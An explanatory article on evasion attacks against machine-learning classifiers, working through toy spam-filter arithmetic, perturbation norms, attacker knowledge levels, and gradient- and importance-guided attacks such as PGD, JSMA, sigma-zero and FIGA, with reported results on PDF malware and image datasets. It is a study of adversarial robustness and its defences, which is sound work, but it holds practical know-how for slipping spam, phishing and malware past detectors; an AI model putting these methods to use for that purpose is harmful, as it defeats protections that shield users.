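# Evasion attacks on machine-learning classifiers: which features attackers change, and how feature selection alters their success

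## What an evasion attack is

An evasion attack changes an input to a trained classifier at test time so that the classifier gives it the wrong label, without changing the model itself. For example, a spammer might reword a message until a mail filter lets it through, or a person might put on a wig to pass a face recognition check under a false name.

A classifier works on numbers, so software first turns each message, file or image into a feature vector x, a list of measurements. For a spam filter, the features might be counts of particular words. The classifier computes a score g(x) from the vector and compares it with a threshold, usually zero. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013), a negative score means "legitimate" and any other score means "malicious".

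Take a toy filter that counts four words: "prize", "free", "meeting" and "report". Suppose that training has produced this score:

g(x) = 3 × prize + 2 × free − 1 × meeting − 2 × report − 1

A message with one "prize" and three uses of "free" has the vector (1, 3, 0, 0) and a score of 3 + 6 − 1 = 8, so the filter blocks it. If the spammer deletes every "free" and adds "report" four times, the vector becomes (1, 0, 0, 4), the score falls to 3 − 8 − 1 = −6, and the filter lets the message through. The difference between the two vectors, (0, −3, 0, +4), is called the perturbation. This classifier is linear, meaning its score is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant.

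### Evasion, poisoning and model theft

The same spammer could attack the filter in other ways. Adding mislabelled messages to the filter's training data is called poisoning. Sending the filter many messages to work out its weights is called model theft, also called model extraction.

In the 2025 edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues sort attacks by the stage of learning at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. Evasion (NISTAML.022) happens at deployment and counts as an integrity violation, an attack that makes a model's predictions serve the attacker's ends. A separate entry (NISTAML.025) covers evasion by an attacker who can only query the model. Poisoning happens during training. Model extraction also happens at deployment, but it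 counts as a privacy compromise because the attacker gains information about the model. In backdoor poisoning, the attacker acts at both stages, planting a pattern in the training data and later adding the same pattern to test inputs. According to Vassilev and colleagues, no other attack in the literature requires control of both training and test data.

On 9 November 2026 NIST released a draft of the next edition, with comments due by 18 December. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, Vassilev and colleagues, 2026) uses "SI" where the 2025 edition used "AI", and NIST's announcement (2026) expands the abbreviation as "Super Intelligence". The draft builds on the earlier series but concentrates on agentic systems, models that take actions as well as make predictions, and adds an index of attacks on them. It lists evasion among its keywords. The classification and identifiers above come from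 the 2025 edition.

### Origins

The first cases were attacks on spam filters. At the MIT Spam Conference in January 2004, John Graham-Cumming showed that one machine-learning filter could learn which words to add to a message so that another filter would accept it. Later that year, Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues showed that spammers could defeat linear filters by inserting "good words", which are typical of legitimate mail. In 2005, Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek studied attackers who learn about a linear classifier by sending it queries.

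In 2013, two groups independently showed that attackers could also evade non-linear classifiers, which many researchers had still hoped would resist attacks better than linear ones. Biggio and colleagues followed the gradient, the direction in which the score changes fastest, to attack small neural networks and support vector machines, which separate two classes by the widest margin they can find. Christian Szegedy and colleagues used a similar method on deep neural networks that classify images, and named the altered inputs "adversarial examples".

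Real attackers often use simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study in which Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain, and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without running any optimisation. In 2022, US federal prosecutors said that a New Jersey man had used several wigs to get fake driving licences past the identity service ID.me, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud.

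### Measuring the size of a change

With no limit on the changes, evasion would be trivial, since the spammer could simply send a legitimate message. An analysis therefore needs a measure of how far the altered input lies from the original. Four measures, called norms, cover most of the literature. For the perturbation (0, −3, 0, +4) they work out as follows:

- L0 is the number of features that change: 2.
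- L1 is the total change, ignoring signs: 3 + 4 = 7.
- L2 is the Euclidean length: √(9 + 16) = 5.
- L∞ is the largest change to any single feature: 4.

The norm determines which attack counts as small. Each of these three perturbations gets the toy message past the filter:

| Change to (prize, free, meeting, report) | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −3, 0, +4) | 2 | 7 | 5 | 4 | −6 |
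| (0, 0, 0, +5) | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | −2 |
| (−1, −2, 0, +1) | 3 | 4 | 2.4 | 2 | −1 |

Adding "report" five times is the smallest of the three changes in L0, because it alters only one feature, but the largest in L∞. An attack is sparse if it changes a few features a lot, and dense if it changes many features a little. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a retrospective on the field's first ten years, draws this distinction for attacks on images. It also applies to other data, such as video, where a sparse attack alters a few frames and a dense one alters all of them.

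The budget is the largest perturbation that the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. Biggio and colleagues wanted the measure to reflect the attacker's effort. A spammer, for example, can change only so many words before the message no longer advertises the product. In a demonstration on handwritten digits, they set an L1 budget of 5,000 grey levels for an image of 784 pixels, each ranging from 0 to 255. This is about the same as turning 20 pixels from black to white. It was enough to make a linear support vector machine label a "3" as a "7", although the altered image only weakly resembled a 7.

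Attackers usually face other restrictions besides a budget. Removing an embedded object from a PDF without corrupting the file is hard, but inserting a new one is easy, so Biggio and colleagues allowed feature counts only to increase in their experiments on malicious PDFs. That rule excludes the first and third rows of the table, and adding "report" five times becomes the smallest change, measured in L1, that gets past the toy filter.

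### Two ways to state the attacker's problem

Write x⁰ for the original input and d(x, x⁰) for the distance to the altered one in whichever norm applies. One formulation looks for the smallest change that evades:

minimise d(x, x⁰) subject to g(x) < 0

Szegedy and colleagues worked in this form, minimising the L2 norm of the perturbation on condition that the network's answer changed to a class they had picked. The other formulation, which Biggio and colleagues used, fixes the budget d_max and looks for the lowest score within it:

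minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

On the toy message, with distance measured in L1, the smallest change that evades the classifier is 4 words, as in the last row of the table, and it leaves the score at −1. With a budget of 7 words, the spammer can lower the score to −7 by deleting the one "prize" and all three uses of "free" and adding "report" three times.

The extra margin is useful to an attacker because, as Biggio and colleagues point out, a defender can easily stop inputs that barely cross the boundary by shifting the threshold slightly. If the toy filter delivered only messages that scored below −2, it would block the 4-word version but still deliver the 7-word one. The margin also helps an attacker who does not know g and must estimate it. If her estimate is 3 points too low, a message she scores at −1 really scores 2, and the filter blocks it. The message she scores at −7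 really scores −4, so it still gets through.

To gain this margin, the attacker makes the largest change allowed, although a smaller one might have been enough. A low estimated score also doesn't guarantee success. Biggio and colleagues note that training does little to constrain a classifier's score in regions where it had no examples, so an estimate there may be badly wrong. They add an optional "mimicry" term to the objective, which draws the altered input towards known legitimate samples, where the estimate is more reliable. With this term, the attack usually follows a less direct path and requires more changes.

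A defender can average the smallest evading distance over many inputs to get a classifier's hardness of evasion. Alternatively, the defender can fix the attacker's budget and measure the share of inputs that an attacker with that budget can get past the classifier.

When a classifier has more than two classes, an attacker may want any wrong label, which *Wild Patterns* calls an error-generic attack, or a particular wrong label, which it calls an error-specific attack. Other authors call these untargeted and targeted attacks. The distinction doesn't apply to a spammer facing a two-class filter, because there is only one wrong label.

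### What the attacker knows

Evasion results mean little unless we know how much the attacker knows about the model. An attacker with perfect knowledge knows the whole model, which for the toy filter is the four words, their weights and the threshold. An attacker with limited knowledge knows part of it, such as the words but not their weights. An attacker with zero knowledge can only query the model, in this case by sending messages and seeing which arrive.

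In the limited-knowledge setting of Biggio and colleagues, the attacker knows the features and the type of classifier but has neither the trained model nor its training data. She collects similar data and trains a surrogate model to stand in for the target. Vassilev and colleagues divide much the same scale into white-box, gray-box and black-box, but draw the boundaries slightly differently. Their white-box attacker has both the model and its training data, while an attacker who has the model and its parameters but not the data is gray-box. Under Biggio and colleagues' definition, that attacker has perfect knowledge, because the trained model is enough to compute g.

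Few real attackers know everything about their target. Researchers still study the perfect-knowledge case because it shows how a system performs against the strongest possible attacker, and because a defence that relies on secrecy may fail once someone discovers it. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical because they require only the interface that ordinary users have.

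### Success rates and the security evaluation curve

The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that the classifier mislabels, but studies differ in which inputs they count. Suppose a spam filter misses 5 of 100 spam messages before anyone alters them, and an attack gets another 38 through. The success rate is 43% if a study counts all 100 messages, but 40% if it counts only the 95 that the filter originally caught. The gap is wider when the classifier makes more errors before the attack, so a success rate is hard to interpret without its denominator.

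A single rate also applies to only one attack budget. A security evaluation curve plots a classifier's performance against the budget, starting from zero, where it shows the ordinary error rate on unaltered inputs. If a classifier resists attack well, its performance worsens slowly as the budget grows.

Biggio and colleagues drew such curves for detectors of malicious PDFs. They took 500 malicious files from a public collection called Contagio and 500 benign ones from the web, split them at random into training and test halves, and repeated the split five times. The features were counts of about 100 keywords that describe a file's structure. They plotted the false negative rate, the share of malicious test files that the detector missed, against a budget of 0 to 50 added keywords. They set the threshold so that the detector wrongly flagged 0.5% of benign files.

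The linear support vector machine missed almost every malicious file after the attacker added as few as 5 to 10 keywords. A non-linear version degraded more slowly. Against both, an attacker with limited knowledge, using a surrogate classifier trained on only 100 samples, succeeded only slightly less often than one with perfect knowledge.

The neural networks seemed much more robust than both, which Biggio and colleagues traced to flat regions of the networks' score, where the gradient is close to zero and an attack that follows it stops after a few steps. When they added the mimicry term, which gave the attack a direction to move in, the networks missed far more files. A security evaluation curve thus shows how a classifier performs under one particular attack, and a stronger attack can make that performance worse at every budget above zero.

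### Feature choice and feature selection

"Selecting features" can mean two things in this field. Feature choice is the attacker's decision about which features to change, such as the words a spammer alters. Feature selection, the standard term in machine learning, is the defender's decision about which features the classifier uses, such as the words a spam filter counts.

The defender's choice of which words to count limits the attacker, because changing a word that the filter does not count has no effect on the score. Suppose the designer of the toy filter removes "report" and leaves the other weights as they are. A spammer who can only add words must now use "meeting", which lowers the score by 1 each time, and needs nine additions instead of five. In practice the designer would retrain the filter on the three remaining words. Retraining might give "meeting" a larger negative weight, so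 that each addition would lower the score by more.

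## Choosing features from the model's gradient

An attacker who knows a linear classifier's weights can calculate the smallest change that evades it. That change depends on the weights and on the norm used to measure it. For the same weights, the smallest change alters a single feature under L1 and every feature under L∞.

### Linear classifiers

Take a classifier with four features and the weights w = (4, 2, 1, 1), and a malicious input x with a score of g(x) = 2. Assume that the attacker can raise or lower each feature by any amount, fractions included. A perturbation δ changes the score by

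w·δ = 4δ₁ + 2δ₂ + δ₃ + δ₄

and the attacker needs this sum to be −2 to reach the decision boundary, where the score is zero. The slightest further change then takes the input across.

Hölder's inequality, a standard result about norms, limits the effect of a perturbation of a given size:

|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖q × ‖δ‖p

Here ‖δ‖p is the size of the perturbation in the attacker's norm, and ‖w‖q is the size of the weights in the dual norm, the one for which 1/p + 1/q = 1. L1 and L∞ are each other's duals, and L2 is its own. Since |w·δ| must be at least |g(x)|, dividing by ‖w‖q gives the minimum cost of evasion:

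‖δ‖p ≥ |g(x)| / ‖w‖q

In each of the three norms, there is a perturbation that costs exactly this much:

| Attacker's norm | Size of w in the dual norm | Minimum cost | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | L∞: 4 | 2 / 4 = 0.5 | (−0.5, 0, 0, 0) |
| L2 | L2: √22 ≈ 4.69 | 2 / 4.69 ≈ 0.426 | (−0.364, −0.182, −0.091, −0.091) |
| L∞ | L1: 8 | 2 / 8 = 0.25 | (−0.25, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25) |

Under L1, a unit of change adds the same distance in every feature, so the attacker changes only feature 1, where each unit lowers the score most. Under L2, a large change to one feature adds disproportionately to the distance, so she spreads the change across the features in proportion to their weights. Under L∞, the distance is the largest change to any one feature, so once she has lowered feature 1 by 0.25, she can lower the other three by the same amount without increasing the distance.

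L0 has no dual because it isn't strictly a norm: doubling a perturbation leaves its L0 size the same. If features could move without limit, changing any one feature with a non-zero weight would be enough. But real features have limits. A pixel, for example, can't be darker than black. If no feature in the example can move by more than 0.4, lowering feature 1 takes only 1.6 off the score, so the attacker has to lower feature 2 as well. To change as few features as possible, she ranks them by weight multiplied by how far each can still move.

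In *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020) use this minimum cost to calculate a classifier's hardness of evasion. For yes-or-no features, such as whether a word occurs in an email, the cost is usually the number of features the attacker changes. Dropping features removes terms from ‖w‖q, but retraining changes the remaining terms, so the formula alone doesn't show whether a classifier with fewer features is easier to evade.

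The PDF experiments of Biggio and colleagues limited the number of added keywords, so they fit the L1 row of the table. The attack on the linear support vector machine kept raising the count of the keyword with the strongest weight. This was usually the same keyword, one found mainly in legitimate files. The attack moved on to the next keyword only when a count reached 100, the upper bound the researchers had set.

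### From weights to gradients

A non-linear classifier has no fixed weights, but it usually has a gradient ∇g(x), which lists the slope of the score along each feature at the point x. For a small perturbation,

g(x + δ) ≈ g(x) + ∇g(x)·δ

so the gradient plays the part of the weights, and |g(x)| / ‖∇g(x)‖q estimates the cost of evasion. The estimate is only good close to x. For example, a support vector machine with an RBF kernel scores an input by its similarity to stored training examples, and its slope along a feature depends on how far the input lies from each example. As the attacker changes the input, a feature that mattered at the start may stop mattering.

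Attackers therefore take small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. The attack that Biggio and colleagues published works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the objective at the current input and scale it to length 1.
2. Move the input a short step in the opposite direction.
3. If the total change now exceeds the budget, move the input back to the edge of the allowed region.
4. Stop when a step no longer improves the objective noticeably.

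In the demonstration on handwritten digits, each step changed the image by 10 grey levels in total, so 500 steps used up the budget of 5,000.

With the mimicry term, the objective becomes

F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) × Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h)

where the sum runs over n known legitimate samples xᵢ. The kernel k is large when x is close to xᵢ, the bandwidth h determines what counts as close, and λ sets the weight of the whole term. This alters the attacker's feature choice. She now also changes features that have little effect on the score, if doing so brings the input closer to legitimate samples. In the digit demonstration, λ = 10 turned the "3" into a visible mixture of a 3 and a 7. On PDFs, mimicry made the attack less successful against linear support vector machines, for which the plain gradient already gives the most direct path, and more successful against the RBF version.

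### The fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent

Most attacks on deep neural networks use the gradient of the loss, the quantity that training minimises by changing the network's weights. The loss is high when the network gives the true label a low probability, so the attacker changes the input to raise the loss.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, does this in one step:

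δ = ε × sign(∇L)

Every feature moves by the full L∞ budget ε, up or down according to the sign of its slope. This is the L∞ row of the table above, and on a linear classifier no L∞ attack with the same budget can do better. With a budget of 0.3, the score in the example falls from 2 to −0.4. On a deep network the slopes change before the step is complete, and Zhong and Liu (2024) note in *Sparse-PGD* that attacks that take several smaller steps perform far better.

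Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard attack of that kind. It starts from a random point within the budget and repeats the update

δ ← Π(δ + α × s(∇L))

where α is the step size, s picks the direction of steepest ascent for the attacker's norm, and Π moves the result back into the budget and the valid range of inputs. For L∞, s takes the sign of every slope, as in FGSM. For L2, it scales the gradient to a fixed length. For L1, two versions called SLIDE and APGD-L1 change only a group of features with the steepest slopes at each step. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, describes PGD as a heuristic search for the "most-adversarial" example, the one with the highest loss within the budget. If PGD fails, a successful perturbation may still exist.

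The linear example suggests that L1 attacks should concentrate their changes on a few features, and they usually do. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) tested how much the attacks depend on this concentration. They kept the L1 budget but capped the change to any single value in the image, and applied the cap at every step of three existing attacks. Across 18 combinations of attack, ordinarily trained network and dataset, caps of at most 32/255 of the full range preserved a median of 97% of the original success and reduced the largest single change by a median of 80%. For example, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes, APGD-L1 evaded a network on 96.0% of the images the network had classified correctly, and on 92.7% when no value could change by more than 16/255.

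A cap of 0.4 has a similar effect in the four-weight example. The attacker lowers feature 1 by 0.4 and feature 2 by 0.2, for a total L1 change of 0.6 instead of 0.5. An image has thousands of values, and if many have similar slopes, spreading the change adds even less to the total. But the attacker has to plan for the cap. When Shirian and colleagues ran an attack without the cap and clipped its changes afterwards, success was up to 88 percentage points lower than with the cap in place throughout. The success of capped attacks varied more across networks trained on attacked images, a defence called adversarial training.

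The choice of algorithm also affects sparsity. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares APGD-L1 with an attack called AFW under a norm close to L1 (p = 1.01). APGD-L1 looked sparser on one measure, but AFW changed fewer features on most networks when measured by L0 count. An attacker therefore can't rely on an L1 budget to keep the number of changed features low.

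### The Carlini-Wagner attack

FGSM and PGD fix a budget and look for the highest loss within it. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published attacks that look for the smallest perturbation that succeeds. They minimise a weighted sum of two quantities: the size of the perturbation and a penalty that is positive as long as the network gives the right answer. In its untargeted form the penalty is

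max(f_y − max f_k, 0)

where f_y is the network's logit for the true class, and max f_k is the highest logit among the other classes. Logits are the raw scores that the network's last step converts into probabilities. The penalty drops to zero as soon as another class overtakes the true one, and from then on the attack only shrinks the perturbation.

If the penalty's weight is too small, the classifier still predicts the true class, and if it is too large, the perturbation is larger than necessary. The right weight differs from input to input, so the attack has to search for it each time, which makes the attack slow.

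The L0 version starts from an L2 solution. It multiplies each feature's change by its slope to estimate its contribution, removes the features that contribute least, and solves the L2 problem again with the rest. For the L2 perturbation in the table, the contributions are 1.45, 0.36, 0.09 and 0.09, which add up to the required 2. The attack would drop features 3 and 4 first.

### The Jacobian saliency map attack

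The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) builds a sparse perturbation by adding features to the set it changes. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, designed it for an attacker who knows the network's structure and weights but not its training data. She picks a target class, which is the wrong class she wants the network to output.

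They tested it on a network that reads handwritten digits from images of 784 pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and has one output for each of the ten digits. The attack runs as follows:

1. Compute the slope of every output with respect to every pixel. This table of 7,840 slopes is the Jacobian.
2. For every pair of pixels, add up two numbers: α, the pair's combined effect on the target class, and β, its combined effect on all the other classes together.
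3. Discard the pair unless α is positive and β is negative, so that brightening both pixels raises the target class and lowers the rest. Give each remaining pair the score α × |β|.
4. Set both pixels of the highest-scoring pair to full brightness and exclude them from further changes.
5. Repeat until the network outputs the target class or the number of changed pixels reaches a limit.

The attack selects pixels in pairs because very few single pixels meet both conditions. In an example from Papernot and colleagues, one pixel has α = 5 and β = 0.1, and another has α = −0.5 and β = −6. Neither qualifies alone, but as a pair they have α = 4.5 and β = −5.9, which gives a score of about 26.6. Larger groups would allow more combinations, but the search would take longer.

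The attack got images classified as the chosen wrong digit in 97.10% of attempts and changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, about 32 of 784. In a smaller trial with one image of each digit and no limit on changes, it succeeded for all 90 combinations of true and target digit. A second version darkens pixels instead of brightening them, and its changes seemed harder to see. Papernot and colleagues also started the attack from a completely black image. For the targets 0, 2, 3 and 5, the pixels it switched on formed a recognisable digit, which suggests that the scores identify features that matter to a class.

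Each digit took less than a second, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. An image of 784 pixels has about 307,000 pairs, while a colour photograph with 150,000 values has about 11 billion. This explains why *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey of attacks on deep learning, describes JSMA as very slow.

### σ-zero

Newer sparse attacks adjust all the features at once and let most of the changes shrink to nothing. The obstacle is that L0 has no useful gradient. A change of 0.01 and a change of 0.5 both count as one altered feature, and making either slightly smaller doesn't alter the count. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace the count with a smooth approximation:

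Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ)

With their setting of σ = 0.001, a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 of a feature and a change of 0.01 as only 0.09, so the attack can gain by shrinking small changes. Choosing σ involves a compromise. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) points out that a large σ makes a smoothed L0 norm behave like the squared L2 norm, while a σ close to zero brings it close to the true count of changed features.

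At each step, σ-zero computes the gradient of the Carlini-Wagner penalty plus the smoothed count, scales it so that its largest entry is 1, and follows it. It then resets to zero every change smaller than a threshold. If the altered input evades the network, the attack raises the threshold to remove more changes. Otherwise, it lowers the threshold. The attack repeats this 1,000 times and returns the successful perturbation that alters the fewest features. When Cinà and colleagues removed the threshold, the attack altered every feature in the input by a small amount.

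They tested the attack on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (a large collection of photographs). The table gives the share of images on which the attack succeeded by changing at most 24 or at most 50 values, and the median number of values changed. Each pixel in a colour image has three values, for red, green and blue.

| Dataset and network | At most 24 values | At most 50 values | Median |
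|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, trained against L2 and L∞ attacks | 83.8% | 99.98% | 16 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L∞ attacks | 76.5% | 95.4% | 11 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L1 attacks | 38.6% | 73.0% | 32 |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 82.6% | 95.9% | 5 |
| ImageNet, trained against L∞ attacks | 50.7% | 65.1% | 23 |

The percentages are of all test images (1,000 for ImageNet). Images the network got wrong before the attack count as successes with zero changes, which raises the success rates and lowers the medians, especially for inaccurate networks. This does not affect comparisons between attacks on the same network. On the ordinary ImageNet network, the closest competing attack had a median of 7 changes and took 232 seconds per image, compared with 1.2 seconds for σ-zero.

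### Sparse-PGD

Sparse-PGD changes at most a fixed number of pixels. A pixel counts as changed if any of its three color values changes, so a budget of 20 pixels allows up to 60 changed values.

Zhong and Liu write the perturbation as δ = p ⊙ m, and the attack updates p and m separately. The mask m is 1 for each pixel that may change and 0 for every other pixel, while p contains the sizes of the changes. Since m already limits how many pixels change, p only has to stay within the valid range of brightness. The attack updates p with the sign of the gradient, as L∞ PGD does.

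The mask is harder to optimise because a pixel is either in it or not. The attack therefore keeps a continuous score for each pixel, updates the scores by gradient ascent, and puts the 20 highest-scoring pixels in the mask. Small changes in the scores often leave the top 20 the same, and the search gets stuck. If the mask stays the same for three consecutive steps without success, the attack assigns new random scores.

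Updating p raises a similar problem, because the true gradient is zero for pixels outside the mask, so their planned changes never improve. A second version of the attack uses an "unprojected" gradient, which updates those changes too. Each version does better on some networks, so Zhong and Liu run both, followed by a random search called Sparse-RS, and call the combination sparse-AutoAttack. They measured robust accuracy, the percentage of all CIFAR-10 test images that a network still classified correctly after an attack on up to 20 pixels. In the table, PGD₀ is ordinary PGD with an L0 budget, and the Sparse-PGD column gives the result of the better version.

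| Network's training | No attack | PGD₀ | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Against L∞ attacks (DKL) | 92.2 | 29.3 | 9.9 | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| Against L2 attacks (DM) | 95.2 | 31.8 | 12.0 | 14.9 | 10.2 |
| Against L1 attacks (APGD-L1) | 80.7 | 39.8 | 17.9 | 25.0 | 16.9 |
| Against Sparse-PGD (sAT) | 84.5 | 78.0 | 75.3 | 36.2 | 36.2 |
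| Against Sparse-PGD (sTRADES) | 89.8 | 86.1 | 81.7 | 61.8 | 61.7 |

Sparse-PGD was much stronger than PGD₀ on the networks in the middle rows but largely failed in the last two rows. Of the images that the sAT network classified correctly, Sparse-PGD changed the label of only about 11%, while Sparse-RS, which changes pixels at random without using the gradient, changed the label of about 57%. Training had made the sAT network resistant to Sparse-PGD but not equally resistant to other changes of the same size.

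### When a full-size change misleads the gradient

A gradient predicts the effect of a small change, but a sparse attack makes large changes, often moving a pixel from one end of its range to the other. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025) found that one-step attacks with an L0 budget put their changes in poor locations, and that the loss is more rugged under L0 than under the other three norms.

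*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) measures how well the gradient predicts the effect of changing a single pixel in the middle of an attack. It compares the predicted and actual changes in the margin, which is the true class's logit minus the highest other logit. The correlation between the two (1 would be a perfect match) was between 0.10 and 0.28 on nine CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, and between −0.21 and 0.04 on five ImageNet networks. On two ImageNet networks trained to resist attacks, changing the pixels at the very top of the gradient's ranking should have reduced the margin but on average increased it. For the sAT and sTRADES networks, the ranking of candidate pixels was reversed, which helps explain why Sparse-PGD did so badly on them.

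The gradient is more useful for other decisions, such as whether to turn each colour of a pixel fully up or fully down, which can be decided from the gradient's sign. With three colours there are eight combinations, and on the RobustBench CIFAR-10 networks the sign gave the best one 26–36% of the time, against 12.5% by chance. On ImageNet, the gradient was also fairly good for ranking the pixels already in the perturbation by how much they contributed, although it was almost useless for ranking new ones.

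The attack built on these findings, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), swaps pixels in and out of the perturbation. It draws new pixels at random, weighted slightly towards those with a high gradient ranking, and sets their colours by the gradient's sign. It follows the ranking more closely when removing pixels. It doesn't retry a pixel until a swap has succeeded, and it keeps a swap only if the loss actually improves. This last rule matters most, since dropping it raised the share of images on which the attack failed by 9.1 to 29.2 percentage points.

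GRS was stronger than sparse-AutoAttack, or within one percentage point of it in robust accuracy, in 17 of 18 tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In eight of the 18, it was significantly stronger. It needed less than half the computation that sparse-AutoAttack can require. Both attacks assume that the attacker has perfect knowledge.

Whether σ-zero or Sparse-PGD is stronger depends on the test. Cinà and colleagues compared σ-zero with Sparse-RS, PGD₀ and both versions of Sparse-PGD, using budgets counted in single values, and σ-zero had the highest success rate in 17 of 18 configurations. On their first CIFAR-10 network, with a budget of 24 values and 1,000 steps, σ-zero succeeded on 77.1% of images and Sparse-PGD on 66.4%. With budgets counted in pixels, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports that σ-zero and PGD₀ left 1.8 to 5.8 times as many images correctly classified as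 sparse-AutoAttack did. But sparse-AutoAttack combines three attacks, each with 10,000 steps, so this result doesn't show that Sparse-PGD alone would beat σ-zero.

### Flat regions, discrete features and decision trees

The gradient is sometimes too close to zero to guide an attacker. The flat regions in the neural networks of Biggio and colleagues come from a sigmoid function at the output, which keeps g between 0 and 1. The slope along every feature then contains the factor g × (1 − g). This factor is 0.25 at an output of 0.5 but about 0.001 at 0.999, so the output flattens as the network becomes more confident that a file is malicious. Besides adding the mimicry term, an attacker can use the values before the final squashing step, as Carlini and Wagner's penalty does. Papernot and colleagues did the same in JSMA because the final layer distorted the derivatives. Some defences flatten the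 gradient on purpose, but an attacker who knows this can use similar workarounds.

Discrete features cause a different problem, because following the gradient often leads to an input that can't exist. Suppose the four features in the linear example are word counts. The best L2 perturbation lowers the first count by 0.364 and the others by less, so rounding it to whole words leaves the message unchanged. The attacker has to compare whole-word changes instead. Removing one instance of word 1 brings the score to −2 and evades the filter, while removing one instance of word 2 brings it to exactly 0, which the filter still treats as malicious.

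When an input has many features, scoring all its neighbours takes many queries. Biggio and colleagues suggest choosing the allowed change closest to the direction indicated by the gradient, provided it also improves the objective. Checking the objective guards against overshooting, since even the smallest allowed change may be too large for the gradient to predict its effect.

A decision tree has no usable gradient. It compares one feature at a time with a threshold, for instance checking whether "free" occurs more than twice, and the results determine a final score. The score is constant between thresholds, so its slope there is zero, and it jumps at each threshold, where the slope is undefined. Biggio and colleagues thought a search heuristic similar to their mimicry term might extend the attack to trees, but left this to future work. However, training a tree also ranks the features by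 how much they helped to separate the classes, and an attacker can use that ranking in place of a gradient.

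## Choosing features by an importance ranking

A feature importance score measures how much a feature matters to a model or to telling the classes apart. An attacker can compute such scores from data and predictions alone, without a gradient. Most of these scores don't show which way or how far to move a feature, so the attacker has to work that out separately.

### Importance scores

When a decision tree learns, it picks the tests that best separate the classes. Suppose that five out of ten messages are spam, and that "free" appears in four of the spam messages and one of the legitimate ones. Gini impurity measures how mixed a group is:

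1 − Σ pₖ²

where pₖ is the share of the group that belongs to class k. For all ten messages, the impurity is 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5. For the five that contain "free" it is 1 − (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.32, and for the other five it is the same. Splitting the messages on "free" therefore lowers the impurity by 0.18. Information gain works the same way but measures the mixture by its entropy, which falls from 1 bit to 0.72, a gain of 0.28. Both scores need only labelled examples, so an attacker who has collected similar messages can calculate them without any model.

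Other scores require a trained model, which can be the attacker's own. Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values among the inputs and measures how much worse the model performs. Recursive feature elimination trains a model, drops the feature that matters least, and repeats, so the features that last longest rank highest. Forward selection starts with no features and repeatedly adds the one that improves the model most. Defenders use the last two methods for feature selection.

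All of these produce one ranking for a whole dataset. LIME and SHAP instead score the features behind a single prediction. As Amich and Eshete (2021) explain in *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks*, both methods make many copies of the input with some features set to zero, run the model on the copies, and fit a linear model to the results. The linear model's weights are the scores. SHAP weights the copies so that the scores estimate Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a payout (here, the prediction) fairly among players (the features).

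For a linear classifier with independent features, a SHAP value is simply the feature's weight multiplied by its distance from the average. Take the toy spam filter and the message with one "prize" and three uses of "free", and assume these average counts:

| Word | Weight | Count in the message | Average count | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| prize | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| free | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
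| meeting | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| report | −2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The SHAP values add up to 8.5. An average message scores −0.5, so the total is 8, the score of this message.

### The Feature Importance Guided Attack

In *Feature Importance Guided Attack, a Model Agnostic Adversarial Attack for Tabular Datasets*, Gressel, Hegde and colleagues (2021) built an attack, FIGA, that uses such rankings. They designed it for tabular data, in which each input is a row of different measurements, such as the length of a web address and the number of images on the page.

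The attacker knows which features the target uses and the average of each feature in each class, but not the learning algorithm or its settings. This makes FIGA a limited-knowledge attack. For a phishing page that should pass as legitimate, it works as follows:

1. Rank the features by any importance score.
2. For each feature, subtract the average for phishing pages from the average for legitimate pages. The sign of the difference gives the direction in which to move the feature.
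3. Scale every feature to between 0 and 1, using the smallest and largest values in the training data.
4. Move each of the top n features in its direction by (ε/n) × Σxᵢ, where Σxᵢ is the sum of all the scaled features of this input.
5. Set any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1.
6. Convert the features back to their original units and round whole-number features towards their original values.

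The published pseudocode subtracts the averages in the opposite order, which would move the input away from the legitimate class. The written description and the reported signs match step 2 as given here.

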